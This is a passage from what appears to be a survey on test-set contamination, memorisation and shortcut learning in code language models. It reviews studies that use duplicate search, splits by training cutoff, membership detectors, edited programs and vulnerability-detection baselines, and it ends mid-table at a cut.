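The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items, which is possible only if the developer has published that data. Such searches have found a lot of overlap. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 15% to 25% near-duplication between training and test sets in data like CodeSearchNet, the collection used to pretrain CodeBERT, and a finding that such overlap can inflate scores by up to 100%.

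How much a search finds depends on what it counts as a copy. Software engineers distinguish four types, which Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, use to study training data:

| Type of copy | What may differ from the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing, layout and comments |
| 2 | Also names and literal values |
| 3 | Also some statements, which may be added, changed or removed |
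| 4 | All of the code, as long as it does the same job |

If a function adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, renaming its variables gives a type 2 copy, and replacing the loop with `n * (n + 1) // 2` gives a type 4 copy. An exact search misses both. A search that first standardises layout and names finds types 1 and 2. Finding type 3 requires a similarity threshold, and a loose one will also flag unrelated functions that contain the same common loop. Comparing text does not reliably find type 4.

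Some recent studies still rely on exact matching. Ke, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal*, collected documents from GitHub, Stack Overflow, LeetCode and other sources for a system that looks up material and adds it to a model's prompt. To prevent leaks, they removed every document with code that exactly matched a test solution, but this would not have removed a copy with one renamed variable.

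The answer may also be in the training data in a form that hardly resembles the test item, such as a solution in another programming language or a blog post that explains the algorithm. Conversely, finding a duplicate shows only that the model could have learned the answer, not that it did.

### Splitting the test by date

When researchers outside the company that trained a model can't search its training data, they can compare the model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. Problems published after the cutoff shouldn't be in its pretraining data.

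In a well-known early study, *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 nearly 5,000 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and submitted its programs to the site's own judge. Codeforces rates each problem's difficulty by how contestants did on it. The table gives pass@1 in per cent, split at the end of September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended according to OpenAI.

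| Difficulty rating | October 2010 to September 2021 | October 2021 to November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 (easy) | 78.1 | 10.5 |
| 1200–1600 (medium) | 42.4 | 0.6 |
| 1700–2400 (hard) | 9.5 | 0.2 |

Extra attempts barely helped GPT-4 on the newer problems. Given five attempts at each medium-difficulty problem, it solved 69% of the older ones at least once, but only 3% of the newer ones.

Huang and colleagues split easy problems at March 2023 and found a similar fall in two open models. DeepSeek-Coder went from 32.7% to 9.0% and CodeLlama from 10.3% to 4.5%. All three models are now long out of date, and their scores don't show what current models can do on new contest problems, but the study is still a useful example of the method.

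A fixed set of problems can only remain unseen for a while, because later models will train on it. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds newly published contest problems and records their dates, so anyone testing a model can select problems from after its training cutoff. The fifth release added problems from September 2024 to January 2025, and the sixth continued to April 2025. GPT-5.5, which has a cutoff of December 2025, could have trained on both of these batches.

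### What a fall after the cutoff proves

Researchers often infer from a drop in scores after the cutoff that the model memorised the earlier problems. This inference is valid only if the later problems are equally hard, the stated cutoff is accurate, no later material has leaked into training, and the code hasn't changed in some other way that makes it harder for the model.

#### Are the later problems equally hard?

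Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, found a case where the models had probably already seen the test data. They gave models the exact sequence of statements a Python program had executed and asked for an input that would make it follow the same path. The programs were solutions to LeetCode problems, and the paths came from the example inputs in the problem descriptions, which a model could have memorised.

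One of the models, o3-mini, had a cutoff of October 2023, while the problems ran to April 2024. These are the percentages of paths for which each reasoning model found a correct input:

| Model | Problems before October 2023 | Problems after October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.8 | 46.9 |
| o4-mini | 67.6 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-thinking | 66.4 | 66.7 |

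The drop for o3-mini on the later problems resembles the Codeforces result but is smaller. However, three models with cutoffs after April 2024 also did worse on the later problems, by 5.8 to 16.0 points, even though their training data could have included those problems too. The paths from the later problems were longer, averaging 289 statements against 220 for the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to difficulty and conclude that leakage is not a primary concern in this test.

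The comparison with other models is a good idea, and the explanation is plausible, since all the models did worse on very long paths. But the data can't rule out a modest effect of memorisation. Judging from the published percentages, only about 64 of the 509 paths come from the later problems, so o3-mini's fall amounts to about four paths. Comparing paths of equal length from the two periods would test the explanation more directly.

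Difficulty is a less likely explanation for the Codeforces result, because GPT-4's scores dropped in every difficulty band. Drift in the ratings also seems unlikely to explain the drop. Ratings depend on who takes part, so if contestants had improved, a problem rated 1000 in 2022 could be harder than one rated 1000 in 2012. But that would lower GPT-4's score gradually, whereas the score fluctuated only slightly for over a decade of problems and then fell steeply around the cutoff.

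#### Is the cutoff accurate, and has anything leaked since?

Xue and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the problems from LiveCodeBench's fifth and sixth releases. Both models have a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025, close to the boundary between the two releases. Xue and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each problem with a new story and new names but the same underlying task. People checked that the meaning was unchanged. If a model was trained on the original wording, it should do worse on the rewritten version.

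The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all tests, first for the original problems and then for the rewritten ones. The models generated one program for each problem in each of five programming languages.

| Model | September 2024 to January 2025 | January to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6 → 34.0 | 37.6 → 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.7 → 22.4 | 28.5 → 30.3 |

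The rewritten problems suggest that Gemini and Claude had memorised different amounts, although their scores on the original problems fell by similar amounts after the cutoff (5.0 points for Gemini and 6.2 for Claude). Claude lost 12.3 points from rewriting on the older problems and nothing on the newer ones, as expected if it had memorised only the older ones. Gemini lost 8.6 points on the older problems and 6.5 on the newer ones, nearly all of which came out after its stated cutoff.

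Xue and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training data includes problems right up to its cutoff. But that can explain only a few of the newer problems, which run to April. The stated cutoff may be too early, or later material may have entered through fine-tuning, which often uses more recent data than pretraining. Or Gemini may simply be more sensitive to wording, since models can fail after small edits even to problems they have never seen.

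Anthropic says Claude's knowledge is reliable up to January 2025, but its training data runs to July 2025. Going by the July date, both sets of problems could have been in the training data, yet rewriting the problems lowered Claude's performance only on the older set. As with new library versions, a model may have trained on few or no copies of a problem from shortly before its cutoff. A tester would count the newer set as unseen if they used the January date instead of the July one.

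Rewriting problems doesn't require a cutoff, so it usefully complements a test by date, but it can change how hard a problem is. Xue and colleagues note that rewriting may have removed ambiguities, which would help the models. The test cases were also checked as part of the process, which may have eliminated programs that had passed only because the original tests were weak. Claude's results on the newer problems are some evidence that the rewritten versions aren't harder in general. However, the five answers to each problem are closely related, so the programs provide less evidence than their number suggests.

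Newer material can also reach a model in other ways. A contest may reuse an old problem, which then looks new because of its date. A coding agent with web access can look up a solution during the test, regardless of its training data.

#### Has the code itself changed?

Scores can also fall because newer code differs from the training data, just as Thomas and colleagues' single-year models predicted newer web text less well.

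This matters little for the Codeforces study. Contest problems are self-contained, and the basic C++ needed to solve them barely changed around September 2021. In CodeS, the pretrained models did slightly better on the newest submissions. So a real shift could hardly explain why GPT-4's score on easy problems fell from 78% to 11% at that date. The best explanation is that it had learned from published solutions to the older problems, whether or not it could reproduce them verbatim.

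Splitting a benchmark by date is much less informative when its tasks use a fast-changing library. Later tasks are less likely to be in the training data, but they also call newer functions. A drop in performance after the cutoff could come from the model not having seen the tasks, from changes in the library, or from both.

### Detecting training data from the model's behaviour

*Membership detectors* try to tell whether a model has trained on a given function, usually from the probabilities the model gives to the function's tokens. A detector should give higher scores to "members", which are items from the training data, than to non-members.

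Li and colleagues built the CodeSnitch benchmark to test nine such detectors on eight code models from the StarCoder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder families. It contains 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++. Half are members, taken from the published or documented pretraining data of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder. The other half are non-members, taken from popular GitHub repositories created after 1 January 2024 and from recent commits, including functions that call newly introduced interfaces. Li and colleagues consider this code too recent for any of the eight models to have trained on it.

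Li and colleagues measured each detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On Python, eight of the nine detectors averaged about 0.6 or less. The ninth, ReCaLL, measures how a function's probability changes when other, unseen functions come before it in the prompt. It averaged 0.796, but it found only 28% of the members even when allowed to flag 5% of the non-members by mistake.

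#### Membership or novelty?

Much of ReCaLL's lead may come from how the experiment was set up. Li and colleagues took the functions in its prompts from the same collection as the non-members. The prompts shared some sequences of more than three tokens with the non-members but none with the members. The prompts could therefore make recent code easier to predict, which would help ReCaLL separate new code from old without detecting any training data.

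Li and colleagues then varied the age of the non-members. They kept 600 members fixed and compared them with 600 non-members from each of three periods. The models stayed the same too. These are the average AUCs:

| Detector | Original non-members | Late 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.578 | 0.629 | 0.738 |
| Min-30%, using only the least likely tokens | 0.571 | 0.613 | 0.737 |
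| Min-30%++, a normalised version | 0.585 | 0.666 | 0.756 |
| Comparison with a smaller model | 0.590 | 0.566 | 0.542 |
| Comparison with edited copies | 0.574 | 0.567 | 0.564 |
| ReCaLL | 0.786 | 0.679 | 0.730 |

The first three detectors seem to perform much better as the non-members get newer. If they measured only membership, the date wouldn't matter, because functions from 2024 and 2026 are equally absent from the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that the models give newer code lower probabilities because it contains less familiar interfaces and names. If so, these detectors are at least partly measuring how new the code is.

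The comparison-based detectors don't show this trend, perhaps because newer code lowers both scores they compare and the changes cancel out. These detectors may be less sensitive to novelty, but two of them are barely better than guessing.

The CodeLlama results give another reason for doubt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that public documentation does not establish that CodeLlama trained on either source of members, so its labels are the least certain. Yet the detector based on average token probability did best on the two CodeLlama models, with AUCs of 0.650 and 0.653, compared with 0.568 to 0.634 for the other six. It may therefore be detecting some other difference between the two sets of functions, although CodeLlama may well have trained on much of the same public code.

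Like duplicate search, detectors can miss edited copies of training data. When Li and colleagues renamed variables in the members but left the non-members alone, the AUC of average token probability on StarCoder2-7B fell from 0.608 to 0.548. When they also replaced some statements with equivalent ones, it fell to 0.466, which means the model had a slight tendency to assign lower probabilities to the edited training data than to code it had never seen.

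A result like this matters for tests of distribution shift because the new code differs from the old by design, so a detector that reacts to novelty will tend to classify it as unseen whether or not the model trained on it. To validate a detector, researchers would need members and non-members from the same projects and period, assigned at random before training.

### Planting test items in known doses

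Researchers who pretrain their own models can control how often each test item appears in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* with MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The results are not about code, but writing out a mathematics solution is more like writing a program than answering a multiple-choice question is.

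They pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text, adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems and their solutions. With up to about 10 copies, the models solved hardly more problems than without contamination. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of all pretraining tokens, a far larger share than a benchmark would normally have in a commercial model's training data.

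The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. In every result they list for the altered problems, with up to 316 copies of the test in pretraining, the models solved at most 0.04%. This is strong evidence that these models had memorised the test without learning to solve such problems. But the models without contamination also scored almost zero, so they had little general ability to build on. A larger model might both memorise the same solutions and learn some mathematics from them.

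Test loss, which measures how well a model predicts the reference solutions, was much more sensitive to contamination than the number of problems solved. With a single copy of the test set in the training data, almost all the models had a lower loss than the estimated minimum for a model of any size trained without it. That minimum is an extrapolation from five small models. The drop in loss need not come from memorised answers, because the added copy also taught the models what MATH solutions look like in general. A control trained on one copy of other MATH problems instead would show how much of the drop this explains.

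#### What later training does to memorised answers

Further pretraining on fresh text weakened the effect of contamination. It lowered test loss for uncontaminated models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, since the test set became a smaller share of their training data. The number of copies alone is therefore a poor guide to the effect of contamination, because ten copies may matter less in a model that trains on far more other text.

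Schaeffer and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training problems. This lowered the test loss for models pretrained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, made no difference at 10 copies, and raised the loss above that. But on altered problems, which none of the models had trained on, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases, so the contaminated models were getting better at mathematics while forgetting the test answers.

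A similar effect could mislead researchers who study catastrophic forgetting in code models. If a model's score on an old benchmark drops after fine-tuning, the model may have lost a real ability, or only some memorised solutions. Testing the model on newly written problems of the same kind, both before and after fine-tuning, would help to tell which.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 also lowered scores, roughly halving those of models with little contamination but cutting those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. At higher temperatures the model more often picks a token that departs from the memorised text, and small models like these couldn't then reach the answer. Scores fell more for long solutions than for short ones because long solutions offer more chances to go wrong. A sharp fall at higher temperature may therefore indicate memorisation, but a capable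 code model might have memorised a solution and still be able to write another one.

### When the tests themselves are faulty

Contamination is harder to recognise if a benchmark also contains faulty tests. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, and The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, describe an audit that OpenAI released on 23 February 2026. OpenAI found that leading models had trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. It also examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

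The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Since OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, the share of flawed tests among the other 362 is probably different.

The two faults can reinforce each other, because faulty tests can favour a model that has memorised the original fix over one that solves the problem correctly. Suppose a test requires a new function to have a name that the issue description never mentions. A capable model that picks another sensible name fails, while a model that has memorised the fix uses the required name and passes.

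The audit also complicates comparisons by date. If newer problems have stricter or less carefully checked tests than older ones, scores will fall even if the programming is no harder and the model has memorised nothing. Evaluators have to check the tests from both periods before comparing scores.

### Separating exposure, difficulty and real shift

An experiment with unpublished problems could measure these causes separately. Researchers would write two versions of each problem, one for an old release of a library and one for a new release. They would then make three copies of an open model whose pretraining data ends before the new release, and continue pretraining each one on the same general data. Copy A would also train on a random half of the problems with their solutions, copy B on the other half, and copy C on none.

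Exactly one of A and B has then seen each problem, so comparing the two on the same problem separates the effect of exposure from that of difficulty. Copy C shows how much performance drops on the new library when no answers have leaked. A reference model trained on plenty of code for both releases, but on none of these problems, shows whether the new versions are inherently harder.

Here are some invented results, as percentages of problems solved:

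| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, on problems they trained on | 80 | 75 |
| A and B, on the other problems | 61 | 50 |
| C, with no leaked problems | 60 | 40 |
| Reference model | 62 | 57 |

A and B look very robust, keeping 94% of their score when tested on the problems in the new release that they trained on. Copy C keeps only 67%. Its score drops by 20 points and the reference model's by 5, so about 15 points of C's drop are due to the shift, assuming that extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points.

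The second row separates knowledge of the library from knowledge of the answers. On the new release, A and B score 10 points higher than C even on problems they haven't trained on, because they learned how to use the library from the leaked solutions to the other problems. This improvement is real and should carry over to other programs. The further 25 points on the problems they did train on come from exposure to those answers.

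Comparing old public problems directly with new private ones would combine the effects of all three causes. In this example, the scores would be 80% and 40%. Of the 40-point gap, 20 points come from exposure to the old problems, 5 from difficulty and 15 from the shift.

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can test it on the paired, unpublished problems, with web access turned off and tests that have been checked. Prior exposure to the test items then can't affect the drop in score from the old release to the new one. The drop for a model with a later training cutoff can be used to correct roughly for differences in difficulty, if that model's training data covers the new release well. To estimate how much exposure has inflated scores on a public benchmark, outsiders can add rewritten versions of its problems and compare several models, as Xue and colleagues did. The unpublished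 problems are useful only while they stay private, so testers also need the company to agree not to train on their prompts.

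## Testing what the model relies on

Testing on unpublished problems rules out memorised answers, but a model can still solve them through a shortcut. Suppose a team collects vulnerable functions from an old video library and safe ones from a newer, tidier project. A detector could learn to recognise the video library and do well on new functions from the same two projects without learning anything about vulnerabilities. To find such shortcuts, researchers edit the test programs, compare the model with much simpler ones, or test it in a setting where the shortcut should stop working.

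### Edits that keep the answer the same

Take this short Python function:

```python
def largest(values):
    best = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > best:
            best = v
    return best
```

The model has to predict what `largest([-3, -1])` returns. The function returns 0, its starting value, because neither number is greater than 0. A model that relies on the function's name would predict −1.

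A meaning-preserving change should not affect the answer. The simplest one gives everything a neutral name:

```python
def f(a):
    b = 0
    for c in a:
        if c > b:
            b = c
    return b
```

Another rewrites the loop:

```python
def f(a):
    b = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(a):
        if a[i] > b:
            b = a[i]
        i += 1
    return b
```

All three versions return 0 for this list. The pattern of a model's answers gives some idea of what it relies on:

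| Original | Renamed | Renamed, new loop | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The model follows the steps, or knows this common mistake in many forms |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | The name misled it |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | It depends on the usual form of the loop, or loses track of the longer version |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | It recognises a search for the maximum and ignores the starting value |

The answers in the last row are perfectly stable but always wrong, so stability is useful only alongside accuracy. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because good names help human readers too, and the `while` version takes more steps to follow.

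The edit also has to preserve the answer to the question the model is asked. If the question were whether the function has a bug, renaming would remove the only sign that it is supposed to find the largest value. The loop rewrite can also change the function's behavior, because the `for` version accepts a Python generator, which has no length, and the `while` version would crash on one.

### How sharply scores fall

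Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, applied such edits to eight open code models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, on 19 benchmarks. When the input was code, they renamed more and more of its variables to random names. When it was a description in English, they had a language model paraphrase it in five versions, each further from the original. For each item they then took the largest fall between one version and the next:

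sensitivity = max over k of (score at step k − score at step k + 1)

A memorised answer is expected to depend on the exact input, so its score should collapse at some point, whereas real understanding should fade gradually. If a model's scores run 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, its sensitivity is 0.1. If they run 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, the sensitivity is 0.5, although the total loss is the same.

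StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks. StarCoder's training data included APPS, so the measure detected a known case of contamination. The training data also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, but StarCoder's sensitivity did not stand out there in the same way. A low sensitivity therefore doesn't rule out contamination.

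Researchers have long suspected that models were trained on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and CVEFixes, a collection of fixes for published vulnerabilities. Yet sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other repair benchmarks, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes for every model. Djiré and colleagues conclude that a high score on a popular benchmark does not necessarily mean leakage, since the models may have learned patterns that generalise.

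That is a fair reason not to assume leakage, but it's weak evidence that there was none. The researchers point out that a model trained on many copies of an item may tolerate small edits to it without having learned anything more general. A model that calls every function vulnerable would also score the same after the variables were renamed.

High sensitivity values are also ambiguous because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model may know too little to handle the edited version. Noise can also raise the value, since the largest of several noisy differences tends to be positive even if the model ignores the edits. Averaging three answers per prompt only partly reduces this effect. Running the same procedure on six identical prompts would show how much of the sensitivity is noise.

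### Training on one edit and testing on another

An obvious remedy is to include edited programs in the fine-tuning data, much as Liu and colleagues did with misspelt prompts. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, devised a procedure to check whether the resulting robustness extends beyond the edits a model has practised on. They fine-tuned six small pretrained models, including CodeBERT, to detect vulnerable C and C++ functions, and prepared 11 kinds of edit. Some renamed things, some reordered them, and some inserted comments or code that never runs. For each edit k, the procedure is:

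1. Fine-tune a detector on the original functions and test it on original functions.
2. Test the same detector on functions with edit k.
3. Fine-tune a new detector on functions with edit k and test it on functions with edit k.
4. Test this new detector on functions with each of the other edits.

If the score recovers in step 3 but not in step 4, the detector has adapted to one edit and is no more robust in general. These are the average changes from the score in step 1, in percentage points, on two datasets:

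| | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit in the test only | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Same edit in fine-tuning and test | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Different edits in fine-tuning and test | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training the detectors on the same edit used in the test recovered about two thirds of the lost performance, but training them on a different edit made them slightly worse on average than not training them on edits.

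The drops are small, but the detectors were only modestly more accurate than a trivial baseline. Their average accuracy on Devign was 65.7%, and since 45.6% of the functions in that dataset are vulnerable, labeling every function as not vulnerable would be right about 54% of the time. A drop of 2.5 points is more than a fifth of the difference between those two accuracies.

The effects also varied widely between edits, which the averages don't show. Renaming the parameters or the function lowered scores by about one point or less, while adding a function and a call to it lowered them by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the model. A detector can therefore pass a renaming test and still depend heavily on other irrelevant features. Djiré and colleagues edited code only by renaming, so their low values on CVEFixes don't rule out such dependence.

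Risse and Böhme also fine-tuned detectors on a random mixture of edits, leaving out the one used in the test. This recovered part of the lost performance, so variety seems to help. But some of the edits are similar (two insert comments, for example), so the detector had sometimes trained on an edit much like the one left out. Leaving out every edit that inserts something would be a stricter test.

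### Edits that change the answer

A detector that always answers "vulnerable" would pass every test based on meaning-preserving changes. Catching it requires edits that change the right answer. Risse and Böhme built such a test from 13,100 vulnerable functions and the developers' patched versions. A detector that gives the same answer for both versions of every function is right exactly half the time.

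After fine-tuning on the standard data, the six detectors averaged 43.4% on these pairs. A model that ignored the patches would give both versions the same label and score 50%. CodeBERT scored only 29.4%, so it must have got both answers wrong in at least 41% of the pairs, calling the vulnerable version sound and the patched version vulnerable. Perhaps this happened because patches add the kind of memory checks that tend to appear in vulnerable functions, though the study did not test this.

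Some of the labels are wrong. The researchers manually checked 100 functions labeled vulnerable and could confirm only 68. But wrong labels should mostly pull scores toward 50%, so they are a poor explanation for a score of 29%.

Fine-tuning on the pairs raised average accuracy on new pairs to 59.8%, but the same detectors scored just 55.9% on the standard test. The gain on pairs may also involve a shortcut, since a patched function is often a little longer than the original and a detector could learn to label the longer one as patched.

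### Simple baselines and stricter splits

Another way to expose a shortcut is to build a model that can use only that shortcut. Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, did this for a related task, deciding whether a commit (a saved set of changes to a project) fixes a vulnerability. They combined 20 existing datasets and trained 270 models on the combined data.

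Their baseline counts words. In its usual form, the method gives each word in a commit the weight

count in this commit × ln(number of commits / number of commits that contain the word)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 commits contain `free`, 900 contain `return`, and a new commit uses each word twice. Then `free` gets a weight of 4.6 and `return` a weight of 0.2. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, learns how strongly each word indicates a fix and adds up the words' contributions. It ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a check that comes before the memory access it should guard from one that comes after.

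The researchers also split the data in three ways. A random split puts commits from the same project in both the training set and the test set. A split by project keeps each project, along with its copies, on one side. A split by time trains on older commits and tests on newer ones. The table gives F1 for about 89,000 commits to C and C++ projects:

| Input | Model | Random | New projects | Later commits |
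|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message and code | CodeBERT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Message and code | Word counts | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Message only | CodeBERT | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Message only | Word counts | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Code only | CodeBERT | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Code only | Word counts | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

CodeBERT did almost exactly as well in every column when it saw only the programmer's commit message, so its fall from 0.88 to 0.58 on later commits is very little evidence that its understanding of code went out of date. Using the message is also circular, because the makers of several of the datasets had found the fixes by searching messages for keywords or vulnerability numbers.

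On code alone, with a random split, CodeBERT scored just 0.02 higher than the word-count baseline. A score of 0.64 is therefore no evidence that CodeBERT uses anything much deeper than word counts, though the small gap doesn't prove that it also counts words.

CodeBERT's lead over the word-count classifier was larger on new projects and later commits, which fits the finding in CodeS that pretrained models handle unusual tokens better. But the lead has little practical value. About 32% of the commits are fixes, so flagging every commit would give an F1 of about 0.48. On new projects, the word-count classifier scored 0.47 and CodeBERT 0.53. With a threshold that flags at most 0.5% of ordinary commits, CodeBERT missed 99% of the fixes in new projects.

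Much larger models did better. On commits from new projects, where every fix had an official vulnerability number, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder-Next reached an F1 of 0.70 but still missed 81% of the fixes at the same limit on false alarms. Loose and colleagues also tried leading commercial models, but Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly named the correct vulnerability number or commit when given only the code change, a sign of contamination.

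A low score doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut either. The researchers examined fixes with official numbers that Qwen3-Coder-Next had missed. In 54% of them, the changed code contained no decisive evidence, so even an expert would have needed to look elsewhere in the project. Many labels are also doubtful, and some predictions counted as mistakes were correct. In a manual check of the main dataset, only 28.8% of the supposed fixes without an official number addressed something plausibly exploitable, or 66.7% by a looser definition.

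Stricter splits only remove shortcuts that don't work across the split. Programmers in different projects describe security fixes in similar words, so a model can still rely on commit messages when it is tested on new projects. CodeBERT scored 0.77 on new projects using the messages alone.

### Does vulnerable code change over time?

To find out why scores fell on later commits, Loose and colleagues sorted the commits by date and moved a window along them, training a new CodeBERT at each position and testing it on the commits that followed. F1 fell from 0.62 in the earliest window to 0.29 in the latest. But later test sets also included more commits from projects not in the training set and a smaller share of fixes.

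That smaller share can lower F1 by itself, because a larger fraction of a detector's alarms are false when positive examples are rarer. This happened with the bug detector that moved from a balanced dataset to a company's repository.

Loose and colleagues conclude that the decline comes mainly from the composition of the dataset. Their analysis supports this but can't rule out an effect of real change over time. Measuring that effect would require a dataset with the same projects and the same share of fixes in every period, which they say existing collections don't provide.

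The same doubts apply to a result that Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025) report in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*. They trained a vulnerability detector on samples from 2012 to 2014. Its F1 was above 0.8 on test samples from the same years but below 0.3 on samples from 2015 to 2023. They attribute the fall to changing code, and illustrate the change with two bugs in which a program releases the same memory twice. In the 2012 bug, the releases are a few lines apart in one function, while in the 2023 bug they happen in separate threads running at the same time.

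This explanation is plausible, since a detector that has only seen the simple case could easily miss the other. But one pair of bugs can't show that the simple kind has become rarer, and the researchers don't break the results down by project or by share of vulnerable code. Differences in either could account for much of the fall. The detector was a recurrent network trained on three years of examples, so the result is weak evidence about models with broad pretraining. The evaluation shows that a detector can fail badly on later code, but not how much of the failure is due to time.

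### Unfamiliar languages

Changing the programming language removes familiar syntax and library calls but keeps the problem the same. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 problems to solve in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which have almost no practical use. Brainfuck has eight commands that act on a row of memory cells. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything out of functions, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. When the researchers counted, GitHub had 684,596 repositories tagged as Python, but only 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

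The prompt included the documentation for the language, and a program had to pass all six tests for its problem. The strongest models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The best result in any esoteric language came from GPT-5.4, which solved 9 of the 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. It had up to five attempts at each problem and saw its program's output after each one. No model solved any problem in Whitespace. In single attempts, the models solved only problems from the easiest quarter.

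So a perfect score in Python does not mean the models can program in any language after reading its manual. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity, because the inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose. Although each language can express any algorithm, a good Python programmer would struggle to write the solutions too.

The results suggest that scarcity of code doesn't fully explain the low scores. GitHub had over 20 times as many repositories for Brainfuck as for Befunge-98, yet the best score was 6.2% in Brainfuck and 11.2% in Befunge-98. A fairer test would use a newly invented language that people find about as easy as Python. Stronger models than the five tested are also now available and may do much better.

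Sharma and Chopra contrast their results with those of Wang et al. (2025), who tested models on four obscure languages that Sharma and Chopra say derive from Python. Solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, one of those four. In the five esoteric languages that Sharma and Chopra tested, three examples added only 0.8 points on average. Perhaps the models adapt well when they can map the new syntax onto a language they already know. But the languages also differ in difficulty, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation.

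### New kinds of problem

Passing EsoLang-Bench would not show that a model can solve new problems. Many of its 80 problems are classics, such as the Caesar cipher and the Josephus problem, whose Python solutions are widely published. A model could recall one of these solutions and translate it.

Testing on newly published problems guards against recall of the exact solution, but a new contest problem may still call for a combination of standard techniques. Another option is to generate problems of a known type and make them progressively deeper. Sharma and Chopra cite Liu et al. (2026), who tested whether models could recognise convex functions. F1 fell from about 1.0 for functions composed to a depth of 2 to about 0.2 at a depth of 100. A model that had learned the rule should do better, although long chains also leave more room for mistakes.

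Success at greater depth would show that a model can extend one family of problems, but not that it can handle an unfamiliar one. To test that, researchers could, for example, withhold every graph problem from training and then ask the model to write programs for graph problems. Like other experiments that control the pretraining data, this is practical mainly with small models.

### Can the model's own signals warn of errors?

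A team that can't rule out shortcuts may at least want a warning when an answer is likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues built a tool called Prom to give such warnings. It sets aside some of the training examples and, for each new input, measures how unusual the model's prediction is compared with the most similar of those examples. It combines several such measures by vote to decide whether to trust the prediction. Across 13 models and five tasks, most of them about making programs run faster, Prom caught 96% of wrong predictions on average while wrongly flagging fewer than 14% of correct ones.

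*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* tests warning signals in models that write code. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote up to ten programs per problem and then judged each program with a single "Yes" or "No". The study asks how well six signals predict two things, whether the program passes its tests and whether the model's verdict on it is right. Three of the signals show the main results:

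- **Confidence** is the probability the model gives to its answer.
- **A probe** is a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers produces just before the answer.
- **A causal probe** does the same with only the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict.

To find the controlling part, the study runs the model on two programs, b and s, and copies part of the hidden state h from one run into the other:

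new h(b) = h(b) + RRᵀ(h(s) − h(b))

The matrix R selects six directions in the hidden state. Training adjusts R until the model, when run on program b, produces the output it would have produced for s.

The table shows each signal's AUC, first in the programming language used to fit it and then in another. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The languages were Python, C++ and Java.

| Prediction | Signal | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss |
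|---|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | Confidence | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.696 → 0.691 |
| Program is correct | Probe | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.859 → 0.693 |
| Program is correct | Causal probe | 0.861 → 0.810 | 0.846 → 0.666 |
| Verdict is right | Confidence | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.542 → 0.536 |
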